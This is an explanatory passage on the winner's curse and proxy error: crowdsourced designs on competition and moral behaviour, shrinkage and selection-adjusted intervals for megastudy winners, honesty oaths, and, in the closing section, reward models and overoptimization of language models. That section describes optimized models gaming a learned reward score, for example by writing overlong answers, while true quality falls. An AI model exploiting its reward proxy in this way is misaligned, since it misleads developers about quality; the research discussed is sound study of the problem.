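The organisers of the bias contest gave every team the same test and let the teams devise the exercises. In a project published in 2023, the organisers, who included Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson of the testosterone trial, instead asked every team whether competition changes moral behaviour and let each team choose how to measure the answer. Competition is hardly a moral enhancer, but the project shows how much a result can depend on which reasonable moral measure researchers pick. The invented trial did not show this source of error separately because it was part of the assumed correlation of 0.3 between money sent and moral conduct.

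### How the teams measured morality

Adam Smith thought that markets civilise people, and Karl Marx expected markets to corrupt them. In the best-known experiment on this question, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design an online experiment that compared people who competed with people who did not. Teams had to pay participants according to their choices and could not deceive them. Ninety-five teams submitted a design, the organisers drew fifty at random, and forty-five of those went ahead. In January 2022 the organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned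 each to a design and one of its two groups. About 400 people finished each design, 18,123 in all.

Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four measured something else. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for pay, and the researchers measured how far they exaggerated. Those in the competition group earned a bonus if they reported more than a rival. In another, people positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competition group, the best of 25 won £10. A third gave symbolic medals for encoding words into numbers, then let people pay a small amount to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

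### A small effect and a wide spread

Pooled over all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse (d = −0.086, 95 per cent interval from −0.144 to −0.027). The effect is less than half the size that psychologists usually call small.

The results varied across designs far more than chance would explain. At the 5 per cent level, competition significantly worsened behaviour in seven designs, significantly improved it in two, and had no significant effect in the other thirty-six. If the true effect had been −0.086 in every design, the chance of even one significant improvement would have been only about one in eight.

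Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.140 to 0.254. The average standard error of a single design was 0.108, so the spread due to design was nearly 1.6 times the typical sampling error. On these figures, about three designs in ten would show competition improving behaviour even with unlimited participants.

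Random assignment makes this estimate informative. When two laboratories get different results, the cause may be their participants, analysis, design or luck. Here all the participants came from the same pool in the same two weeks, and the organisers analysed every design in the same way, which left only design and luck. The size of the groups determines how much variation to expect from luck, and the rest must come from the designs. This remaining variation is a form of proxy error, since each design's true effect differs from the average over all the designs by an amount that recruiting more people would not reduce.

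The variation in results does not seem to come from a few bad designs. Before the data came in, each team rated how informative ten other designs were, and these ratings explained almost none of the variation. The type of moral measure, the presence of a cash prize, and whether cheating helped people win together accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variance between designs. In four designs, more people dropped out of one group than the other, but allowing for this lowered the spread only to 0.153.

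An earlier project, *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), had found the same thing on other questions. Fifteen teams wrote materials to test five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition, with more than 15,000 participants. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions, and the teams' skill explained practically none of the variation.

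Researchers learn little about this problem by repeating one design in another place. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared projects that ran the same experiment on different populations with projects that ran different designs on one population. The median standard deviation of the true effects was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs. However, only two projects varied the design, and the populations were mostly Western students, who may be unusually alike.

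### Adding the design to the reliability formula

The reliability formula for the invented trial divides the variance of the candidates' true effects by the total variance of their measured effects. Holzmeister and colleagues add the variance between designs to the sampling variance when someone wants to generalise from one study to a hypothesis. The same addition works here. The two papers call the standard deviation between designs τ, but the invented trial already uses τ for the spread of the candidates, so call it δ:

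B = τ² / (τ² + δ² + s²)

A candidate's true effect now means its average effect over all the reasonable designs that researchers might have used. The formula also assumes that each candidate's deviation in a given design is independent of the other candidates' deviations. With τ = 0.15, δ = 0.169 and thirty people per group,

B = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0286 + 0.0667) = 0.19

The expected true effect of a candidate with a measured effect of 0.65 falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Because the measured effects are also more spread out, the winner of a new comparison among forty such candidates would have, on average, a measured effect of about 0.74 and a true effect of 0.14.

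| People per group | Reliability, sampling error only | Reliability with design error | Winner's measured effect | Winner's average effect across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The choice of experimental design matters little in the smallest trials, where sampling error causes most of the variation, and matters most in the large trials that people tend to trust. With 500 people per group, the earlier formula implied that 85 per cent of the variation between candidates was real, but allowing for the design cuts this to 41 per cent. Even with unlimited recruitment, more than half of the winner's measured effect would be due to the choice of design.

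### Whether 0.169 is the right figure for a drug

The figure is probably too large for this purpose. The teams chose how to create competition as well as how to measure morality, so 0.169 includes variation from both, whereas 24 units of oxytocin are the same treatment in any game. Some measures may also give larger effects for every treatment, perhaps because people's answers vary less. If researchers test all forty candidates with the same measure, a shift that affects them all equally doesn't change which one wins. Only design error that differs between candidates can change the winner, and the project could not isolate it because it studied a single treatment.

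*Fifty-five Crowd-Sourced Designs Assessing Carbon Pricing Support* (Holzknecht, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller spread when 55 teams tried to raise Americans' support for a carbon price. The standard deviation of the true effects was between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on the outcome, even though the teams had devised different treatments. In the invented trial, the ceiling on reliability would be 0.82 at a standard deviation of 0.07 and 0.61 at 0.12, instead of 0.44. At the median of 0.23 from Holzmeister and colleagues, it would be 0.30. The ceiling could therefore be almost anywhere between 0.30 and 0.82. An experiment testing several drugs on several moral measures at once would narrow that range, but nobody has run one yet.

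Another objection is that the spread may reflect real differences between the designs rather than error. In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023), a member of one of the 45 teams suggests that the question may be too general to answer without a context. In that team's experiment, people played a number-guessing game and then a game of honesty. The overall effect was −0.1 and not significant, but the losers became more dishonest (d = −0.34) while the winners did not. Like the oxytocin result in distrustful men, this pattern was found only by exploring the data and needs its own test. If it is real, a design with more losers would show a larger effect, and the difference would reflect how competition affects people.

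A prison service that wanted only to reduce cheating would care about a drug's effect on cheating, not on donations. But researchers who call a drug a moral enhancer are making a claim about moral behaviour in general. Huber and colleagues make the same point about the mouse experiment, which used one very specific procedure to test whether markets erode moral values. If the claim is general, any part of the result that depends on the procedure is error.

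### What the forty-five designs have in common

The spread between designs reflects only the errors that differ from one design to another. Every experiment in the competition project took place online among anonymous strangers, lasted no more than fifteen minutes and paid an average bonus of at most £1.70. If people treat such situations as a game, the results of all 45 designs could differ from daily life in the same direction, and the spread would not show it.

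So the 0.169 is at best a rough minimum for how far any one measure is from moral conduct outside the laboratory. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) had the same participants play several games, then compared their choices with how they behaved in the field and how they said they had behaved in the past. The games explained both poorly. That result concerns differences between people, and a treatment's effects might carry over better or worse, although Forscher and colleagues' results on implicit bias give little reason for optimism.

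The invented trial allowed for the whole distance with its correlation of 0.3, and the design error accounts for part of it. On the project's figure, a candidate's true effect in one design correlates with its average effect over all designs at √0.44, or 0.66. For the overall correlation to be 0.3, that average would have to correlate with moral conduct at 0.3/0.66, or about 0.45. Testing each candidate with every conceivable laboratory measure would then raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.45 and no further. (Multiplying the new B by 0.3 would be a mistake, because it would count the design error twice.)

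### Several measures for each candidate

If one measure is a noisy sample of the possible measures, a researcher can use more of them. When k measures each have their own groups of volunteers, and the researcher averages the results, both kinds of error shrink:

B = τ² / (τ² + (δ² + s²)/k)

The table compares ways of screening the forty candidates. Each trial has its own placebo group. The second row assumes that every volunteer completes three tasks, that scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3, and that doing one task does not affect the next.

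| Screening programme | Volunteers | Winner's average effect across designs |
|---|---|---|
| One measure, 30 per group | 2,400 | 0.14 |
| Three measures on the same people, 30 per group | 2,400 | 0.19 |
| Three measures, separate groups of 30 | 7,200 | 0.21 |
| One measure, 500 per group | 40,000 | 0.21 |
| Five measures, separate groups of 100 | 40,000 | 0.27 |

Using three measures with groups of 30 identifies as good a candidate as using one measure with groups of 500, with less than a fifth of the volunteers. Some of that advantage comes from the diminishing returns of very large groups. A fairer comparison is with one measure and groups of 90, which also takes 7,200 volunteers and yields a winner with an average effect of 0.18. Using three measures improves on that by 16 per cent, but the gain would be only about 3 per cent if the design error were 0.07.

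The cheapest option is to give the same volunteers several tasks, as Dreber and colleagues did with testosterone, because it needs no extra people. It also gives the least certain results, because someone who has just given money to charity may feel entitled to cheat at dice, and a single dose may wear off before the last task. With three tasks, using separate groups avoids these problems but triples the cost, and in a drug study each volunteer needs a medical check and a laboratory visit as well as a payment. Holzmeister and colleagues, who recommend studies that combine many designs, accept that this would mean fewer and more expensive studies.

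Adding measures helps only if their errors differ. Two sorting tests for racial bias, like the pair in the contest, would be little better than one. A dice game, a donation and a trust game would work better, though a drug that made people careless with money could distort all three. An average can also hide opposing effects, since a drug that made people both more generous and more dishonest might score zero. Researchers should report each measure separately as well as the average.

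Researchers should also commit to their measures before they see any results. Holzmeister and colleagues warn of "design hacking", in which researchers pilot several procedures and keep the one most likely to give a significant result. Based on the competition project's figures, a researcher who tried one treatment with five designs of 400 people each and reported only the best result would overstate the treatment's average effect by about 0.23. With unlimited participants, the overstatement would still be about 0.20.

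## Choosing the best message from a megastudy and correcting the estimate

The competition project kept the question fixed and let the moral measure vary. In a megastudy, researchers randomly divide one large sample among many interventions and a shared control group, and compare them all on the same outcome measure. The implicit-bias contest was an early megastudy. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend the design to policymakers who have to pick one or two solutions from many ideas. They also warn that the estimated effect of the winner will probably be too large, and advise adjusting it downwards.

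The clearest example of that adjustment comes from an experiment on health messages, not moral enhancers. It is useful because the experiment was large and the researchers published the result for every group, so others could redo the analysis without the patients' private records.

### Nineteen texts about a flu vaccine

Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested whether text messages increased flu vaccination among patients with upcoming doctor's appointments at two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger Health. They compared nineteen versions that differed in wording, timing and number of messages. Each version went to about 2,365 people, and a control group received no messages. In the control group, 42 per cent were vaccinated. The average version raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points and the best one by 4.6. Hameiri and Moore-Berg (2022), in *Intervention Tournaments*,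 report that six of the nineteen gains were significant.

The best text told patients that a vaccine had been reserved for them. Milkman and colleagues estimated that it raised the vaccination rate by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 42 per cent, a relative increase of 11 per cent. Someone who saw only a chart of the results would conclude that this text was more than twice as effective as the average one.

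Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022), in *Making megastudies more effective*, tested that conclusion with an imaginary experiment in which nineteen people each flip the same "treatment" coin about 2,365 times and a twentieth flips a control coin. The treatment coin lands heads 44.1 per cent of the time and the control coin 42 per cent, so every treatment has the same true effect, 2.1 percentage points. In a thousand simulations, the best of the nineteen flippers beat the control flipper by 4.0 points on average. By the same calculation as before, that flipper would have raised the number of heads by 10 per cent and been 2.3 times as "effective" as the average flipper.

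A vaccination rate of 44.1 per cent in a group of 2,365 has a standard error of √(0.441 × 0.559/2,365), or about 1.02 points. The highest of nineteen draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. Luck therefore adds an average of 1.84 × 1.02 = 1.9 points to the true 2.1, which reproduces the 4.0.

If all nineteen texts worked equally well, the best would typically lead the average by slightly less than the real winner did, and would lead by 2.5 points or more about one time in nine. Milkman and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the texts were equally effective. That doesn't prove they were, because detecting a one-point difference between two texts with 80 per cent power would take nearly 39,000 people per text.

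### Shrinking the estimates

The bias formula from the invented trial depends on how much the true effects vary, which a real researcher has to estimate. Empirical Bayes methods estimate this variation from the experiment itself. Bowen and colleagues explain the idea by imagining that someone locks away the result of one text. If the other eighteen raised vaccination by 2.1 points on average, 2.1 is a sensible guess for the nineteenth. When the researcher unlocks the result, they should move the guess toward it only as far as its precision justifies.

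The James–Stein method is the best-known way to decide how far. It replaces each result with

average + B × (result − average)

and calculates the multiplier as

B = 1 − (k − 3) × s² / S

where k is the number of treatments, s is the standard error of each result and S is the sum of the squared distances between the results and their average. If the treatments all work equally well, S reflects only sampling error, and subtracting 3 from k makes B zero on average. If they differ greatly, S is large and B is close to 1. On average, this gives a smaller total squared error than the raw results whatever the true effects are. The guarantee covers the total and not each treatment, so a truly outstanding text will usually end up with too low an estimate.

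Other methods fit a distribution to the true effects, either assuming a shape, such as a normal curve, or letting the data determine it. To compare the methods, Bowen and colleagues randomly split the data in half fifty times, each time fitting every method to one half and measuring how well it predicted the other. They had no patient records, so they rebuilt the data from the published rates. For example, a group with a rate of 44 per cent became 1,041 vaccinated and 1,324 unvaccinated people. The most accurate method was designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and its average squared prediction error was 37 per cent lower than that of the raw results.

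That method pulled the texts' estimated effects 85 per cent of the way towards their average of 2.1 points, which cuts the winner's gain from 4.6 points to about 2.5 (2.1 + 0.15 × 2.5). The other methods shrank the estimates by between 71 and 88 per cent, which puts the winner's gain between 2.4 and 2.8 points. The winning text is probably about a fifth better than the average text, although its uncorrected estimate was more than twice the average.

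Shrinkage does not correct error in the control group. The researchers measured all nineteen gains against the same 2,365 people, whose vaccination rate has a standard error of 1.0 point, so the true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4.1 points. A common remedy when testing k treatments is to make the control group about √k times as large as each treatment group, which is a little over four times for nineteen texts.

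### Intervals that allow for the selection

The ordinary 95 per cent interval for the winner's vaccination rate is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the text before they saw the results. Its lower end is 44.6 per cent, above the average text's 44.1 per cent, which makes the winner seem reliably better than a typical text.

A projection interval does not need this assumption. The researcher widens all nineteen intervals until there is a 95 per cent chance that every one of them contains its true rate. The winner's interval then has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing its true rate, whichever text wins. With nineteen independent results, each interval must extend about 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The winner's lower limit falls to 43.7 per cent, below the average text's rate.

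Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a more exact approach. Given that a message won, their method finds the range of true rates that would make its score unsurprising. This interval is almost the same as the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, but it can become extremely long when the lead is small, because luck could easily explain the win. Their hybrid method limits the length by cutting the interval off at the ends of a very wide projection interval. For the flu texts, the hybrid interval's lower limit is 43.8 per cent.

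Unlike shrinkage, these intervals do not assume that the texts resemble one another. But a projection interval is still centred on the inflated 4.6, so it is a poor guide to the most likely gain. A researcher who picks a winner should report a shrunken estimate of its effect and use one of these intervals to show the uncertainty.

### The same corrections at a gym and a pharmacy

Bowen and colleagues also reanalysed two other megastudies that Milkman led. One tested 53 programmes of messages and small payments on about 61,000 members of a gym chain over four weeks. Collins (2022) reports in *Megastudy scepticism* that members in the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week, and that the best programme, which paid people for returning after a missed workout, added 0.40 visits. Collins points out that each group had only about a thousand people, so even the best programme was statistically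 distinguishable from fewer than half of the others.

The results for four messages in this experiment give an idea of how noisy the estimates are. Telling people that many Americans exercise and that the number is rising added 0.35 visits a week, but telling them only that many exercise lowered visits by 0.03. Telling people that few Americans exercise added 0.19 visits, but only 0.05 when the message also said the number was rising. It is hard to think of a theory of motivation that predicts all four results.

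The other megastudy tested 22 texts about flu vaccination on Walmart pharmacy customers. It included 680,000 people, roughly 30,000 per group, and all 22 texts did significantly better than no text.

| | Penn-Geisinger texts | Gym programmes | Walmart texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments | 19 | 53 | 22 |
| People per group | about 2,365 | about 1,100 | about 30,000 |
| Shrinkage, most accurate method | 85% | 77% | 7% |
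| Shrinkage, range of methods | 71–88% | 8–77% | 7–24% |
| Average treatment | 44.1% vaccinated | 0.17 extra visits | 31.4% vaccinated |
| Winner's lower limit, ordinary interval | 44.6% | 0.20 | 31.8% |
| Winner's lower limit, projection interval | 43.7% | 0.07 | 31.5% |

The methods' estimates differ most for the gym megastudy. James–Stein shrinks the results by only 20 per cent, which would leave the winner with about 0.35 extra visits a week. The two methods that shrink them by 77 per cent would leave it with about 0.22. When Bowen and colleagues tested the methods on held-out data, these two beat James–Stein at least 91 per cent of the time. Duckworth and Milkman use James–Stein as their example of a correction, so a researcher who follows their advice without checking other methods may correct too little.

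The corrections hardly matter in the Walmart megastudy, as the reliability formula predicts. The standard error is about 0.27 percentage points with 30,000 people per group, and the standard deviation of the true rates is about 0.5 points, so the reliability is 0.77.

However, most of the real difference between the Walmart texts came from sending reminders on more than one day. Ten of the best eleven did this, and only one of the worst eleven did. When Bowen and colleagues analysed only the eleven multi-day texts, the methods shrank the results by 72 to 100 per cent, even though these texts went to more than 300,000 people. The experiment showed that repeated reminders work better, but not which wording was best. A researcher should therefore shrink a result towards the average of similar treatments, as with the serotonin drugs in the invented trial.

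### Testing the winner again

Another way to correct the estimate is to test the winner on new people, as the organisers of the bias contest did. The second result is unbiased as long as the researchers report it however it turns out.

The size of the new sample depends on the claim being tested. If the winning flu text adds 2.5 points, as the shrunken estimate suggests, a trial would need about 6,300 people per group to have 80 per cent power to confirm that it beats sending nothing. Confirming that it beats an average text would take about 275,000 per group, because the expected lead is under 0.4 points. If the raw lead of 2.5 points over the average text were real, about 6,200 per group would be enough.

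Combining the first result with the retest also requires shrinkage, as it did for oxytocin. The invented enhancer measured 0.65 with 30 people per group. Suppose a retest with 200 per group gives 0.20. Pooling the two samples gives 0.26. Multiplying this by 0.72, the reliability of a trial with 230 per group, gives 0.19, slightly below the retest alone. After correction, the first trial adds almost nothing because it was so small.

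The evidence on the winning flu text is mixed. Duckworth and Milkman write that two further studies confirmed the value of wording like that of the Walmart winner, which said that a vaccine was "waiting for you". One of those studies is the Penn-Geisinger megastudy, which can't serve as a retest of its own winner. That similar wording came first in two separate experiments is still some evidence for it. But Bowen and colleagues cite later research by Buttenheim and colleagues, which suggests that the Penn-Geisinger winner's language works no better than telling patients that a vaccine is available.

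Collins proposes designing the study so that the organisers retest the best programmes from the first four weeks on new gym members for another four. This would check both the ranking and the size of the effects. He also warns that doing this repeatedly at the same gym would increasingly favour programmes that suit that gym and its members.

### Sending more people to the better treatments

Most megastudies assign equal numbers of participants to every treatment, so many participants receive treatments that have no chance of winning. Adaptive assignment changes the numbers as results come in. One version, exploration sampling, estimates the probability p that each treatment is the best and assigns new participants in proportion to p(1 − p). This puts the most participants in the treatments whose chance of being the best is closest to even, and hardly any in those that are almost certainly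 not the best. In a simpler version, researchers drop the worst remaining treatment after each stage until only one is left.

Bowen and colleagues simulated both versions with data based on the Penn-Geisinger results. With 50,000 participants, adaptive assignment raised the chance of finding the truly best text by 14 percentage points, from about a third to nearly a half, and halved the length of the projection interval for the winner. The chosen text also led to two or three more vaccinations per thousand people, an improvement of about a fifth.

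The last figure may be too high. If two or three per thousand is a fifth, the text chosen under equal assignment must have beaten the average by 10 to 15 per thousand in the simulations, but the shrunken estimate for the real winner is only about 4 per thousand. The simulated lead is probably larger because each simulation began by resampling the data, which added a second round of sampling error to the differences between texts. If the real texts differ less than the simulated ones, adaptive assignment would help less.

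An adaptive design works better when one treatment stands out. Bowen and colleagues recruited 1,500 people online to press two keys alternately for up to ten minutes. Only one of the sixty treatments paid for points, at a cent per hundred. In their simulations, equal assignment identified the paid treatment only 55 per cent of the time. It would have needed four times as many people to match the adaptive design's precision.

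Adaptive assignment reduces the winner's curse, because the winner ends up with a large group, but doesn't eliminate it. It also makes the groups unequal, so ranking by raw scores is no longer fair, and Bowen and colleagues choose the winner by shrunken estimates instead. The organisation running the experiment must also be able to change the assignment as it goes, and Duckworth and Milkman report that even equal assignment has been difficult for many partners. A laboratory testing moral enhancers would find this easier, since a trust game produces its result within hours.

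### Twenty-one honesty oaths

Two recent megastudies measured outcomes closer to moral enhancement, and both corrected the estimates for their winners. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested whether promising to be honest makes people more honest. Nature Human Behaviour published the final version as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). The researchers collected 98 ideas from 44 experts, chose twenty oaths, and added a plain one: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study". They assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of the 21 oaths or to none, nearly a thousand per group.

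Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers into odd and even. They then reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount as a "tax", which went to the Red Cross. Anyone could under-report, though someone with average earnings could gain only 17 pence from it. The outcome was the share of actual earnings that people reported, which averaged 82.3 per cent without an oath and 86.2 per cent with one.

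Ten oaths produced significant improvements of 4.5 to 8.5 points. The most effective was the plain oath with a more specific ending, "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It cut the share of people who under-reported from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent. James–Stein shrinkage reduced its estimated effect from 8.5 to 7.4 points.

Both figures come from a regression model. The plain difference between the two groups' averages is 7.4 points before correction, and applying the James–Stein formula to the published averages lowers it to about 6.5. Either way, the correction lowers the winning message's estimate by only about one point. The 21 averages have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, nearly twice what sampling error alone would produce, so B is about 0.74.

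The winner's advantage over the plain oath was smaller, at 5.2 points in the regression model. After correction for twenty such comparisons, no oath did significantly better than the plain one. Zickfeld and colleagues accept that they may have had too few people to detect these differences. They did not retest the winner on a new sample.

The ranking shows the same pattern as the bias contest. The two best oaths referred to the task or its rules, and the second had people acknowledge that misreporting was forbidden in the study. The researchers found no credible evidence that oaths appealing to trust, empathy or an honest character had any effect. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that the successful oaths left less room for excuses. The effect may be a real improvement in honesty, but people may also have learned from the oath that under-reporting counted as cheating and wasn't an acceptable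 way to play the game. An oath that works this way would do less for someone filling in a tax return, who already knows that lying is illegal.

Zickfeld and colleagues say that the oaths may work differently for real taxes, where much more money is at stake. They are also unsure how long the effect lasts. People who took an oath just before reporting their earnings reported 87.4 per cent of them, compared with 85.0 per cent for those who took it before the sorting task, a few minutes earlier.

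### Seventeen ways to encourage climate advocacy

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make Americans more active on climate change. Whether that is a moral improvement depends partly on one's view of climate policy, but the outcomes were civic acts such as donating and writing to a representative. Experts submitted sixty ideas, and the researchers tested sixteen new exercises of about five minutes each, plus one that had worked well in an earlier megastudy. The control group watched a video on tying knots. The analysis included 31,324 people.

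An exercise describing successful campaigns and the good feeling of taking part did best on raising public awareness, adding 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100 (d = 0.30), and on political advocacy, adding 6 points. A message about keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred did best on financial advocacy, also adding 6 points. The winner changed again for commitments to fly less and eat less beef. No winner was significantly better than the runner-up, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

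Goldwert and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for 68 comparisons, which limits false positives but does not change the estimates. They also applied James–Stein shrinkage, but reported those results in the supplement and the uncorrected 10-point gain in the abstract. The correction cannot matter much for that gain. Its standard error is about one point, of which roughly 0.7 comes from the treated group. If all seventeen exercises worked equally well, the best would still exceed the average by about 1.3 points through luck, which is a small part of the 10 points.

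A bigger worry is that the effects may not last. Two weeks later the researchers invited everyone back, but only a quarter returned, and among them no exercise differed detectably from the control. Goldwert and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Yet with about 450 people per group, a test comparing only a single exercise with the control would almost certainly have detected a lasting effect of 0.30, and would have had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.15. The largest effect had therefore probably faded considerably, unless the people who returned were unusual. They may well have been, since they were on average nine years younger than the original sample.

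### What a corrected winner is good for

Researchers who run megastudies can reasonably defend choosing the top-ranked message despite the winner's curse. Large effects survive shrinkage, as those of the best oath and the Walmart reminders did. Ranking can help even when the estimates are inflated, because the choice depends only on the order. The alternative to a noisy ranking is usually expert opinion, which does badly. The experts who worked on the oath project predicted how much each oath would help, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results, and no group of forecasters picked the winner.

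After shrinkage, the best Penn-Geisinger text leads the average text by just under 0.4 percentage points. Even that small advantage can be worth having, because a health system that sends a million reminders would get nearly 4,000 extra vaccinations for the same sending cost.

The size of the estimate matters when the treatment costs money. The gym researchers valued each extra visit at $1.66 to $3.71 in reduced health spending. The best programme would be worth $2.66 to $5.94 per member if it added 0.40 visits a week for four weeks, but $1.46 to $3.26 at the shrunken estimate of 0.22. A programme costing $3 per member might therefore seem worth funding on the first estimate but lose money on the second.

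None of these corrections fixes proxy error, because they all target the true effect on the measure. If a drug changes the measure without improving what it is meant to capture, adaptive assignment will only identify that drug sooner.

Proxy error can arise even with an outcome as concrete as vaccination. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (Patel, Fogel and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 2,000 participants at a health system that was introducing a COVID-19 vaccination policy for its employees. Texts offering a reserved date raised compliance by 4.9 percentage points within two weeks. By four weeks, near the policy's deadline, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The texts seem to have brought vaccinations forward without persuading many people who would otherwise have refused. A larger trial that stopped after two weeks would have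 estimated the early gain more precisely but would not have shown whether it lasted.

Collins also questions whether a winner would still be best elsewhere. The case for megastudies is that results from different settings are hard to compare. If so, a ranking from one gym chain may not hold at another, and neither shrinkage nor a retest at the same chain would show whether it does.

The corrected figures help researchers decide how much weight to give considerations the experiment did not measure. Collins found the Penn-Geisinger winner slightly deceptive, since it told patients that a vaccine had been reserved for them. A health system might tolerate that for 2.5 extra vaccinations per hundred patients but not for fewer than 0.4. Similarly, if the best of forty moral enhancers is only marginally ahead after shrinkage, a researcher would do better to choose among the top few by their side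 effects.

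## Language models trained against a learned score

The organisers of a megastudy compare a few dozen messages that people have already written, and stop once they pick a winner. AI companies also select by an imperfect score, but they may apply it to thousands of candidates or use it to change the system that produces them. That system is usually a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing.

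A newly trained language model can continue almost any text, but its output often isn't what the user wanted. Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect human judgements of answers and train another model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score is a proxy for human approval, which is a proxy for the quality of the answer.

### How human choices become a score

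For each of many prompts, the language model writes two answers and a person marks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to produce one number for each answer instead of text. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores, r:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

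Some errors in the scores are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the one it scores highest is still the best. Errors cause trouble when they favour some answers over others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the example of length. If longer answers were better in the comparisons people made, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

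### Choosing among answers

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of forty moral enhancers was the same procedure with n = 40.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the average, over the new answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats. At 1 nat, a typical new answer is about 2.7 times as probable as before.

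For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

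KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u

For the best of n answers, the average of ln u is −1/n, and so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats for the better of two answers, 1.4 for the best of ten, 3.6 for the best of a hundred and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute to move even a modest distance from the original model.

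Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two answers share a rank, but a model may write the same answer several times. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, always choosing the better one doubles that answer's probability, so the true KL can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that repeats are rare, as with most long answers.

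### Changing the model

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, whereas best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. The language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, a training program adjusts the language model's parameters slightly, and the adjusted model writes the next batch.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, in proportion to the KL divergence of the trained model from the original. In theory, the best model under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An answer that the original model almost never produced can therefore become common if its score is high enough.

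Best-of-n can only select from answers the original model happens to produce. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the changes can accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

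### A large model in place of human judges

To measure how this optimization affects the answers' true quality, researchers need to judge answers at many points along the way. Human judges are too expensive, because the changes are often small and each point needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

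The gold model had 6 billion parameters and had learned from human choices. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They set the original model's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

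At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Researchers call this overoptimization. Developers who looked only at the score they were training on would have seen steady improvement throughout.

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each method. They described the distance from the original model by d = √KL. The square root is a natural choice, because the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 ln n) and the KL divergence of best-of-n grows as ln n. If scores are normal, the proxy score of the chosen answer therefore rises almost in proportion to d. The gold score follows

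best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are numbers estimated separately for each method and each proxy. In both curves α pushes the gold score up and β eventually pulls it down.

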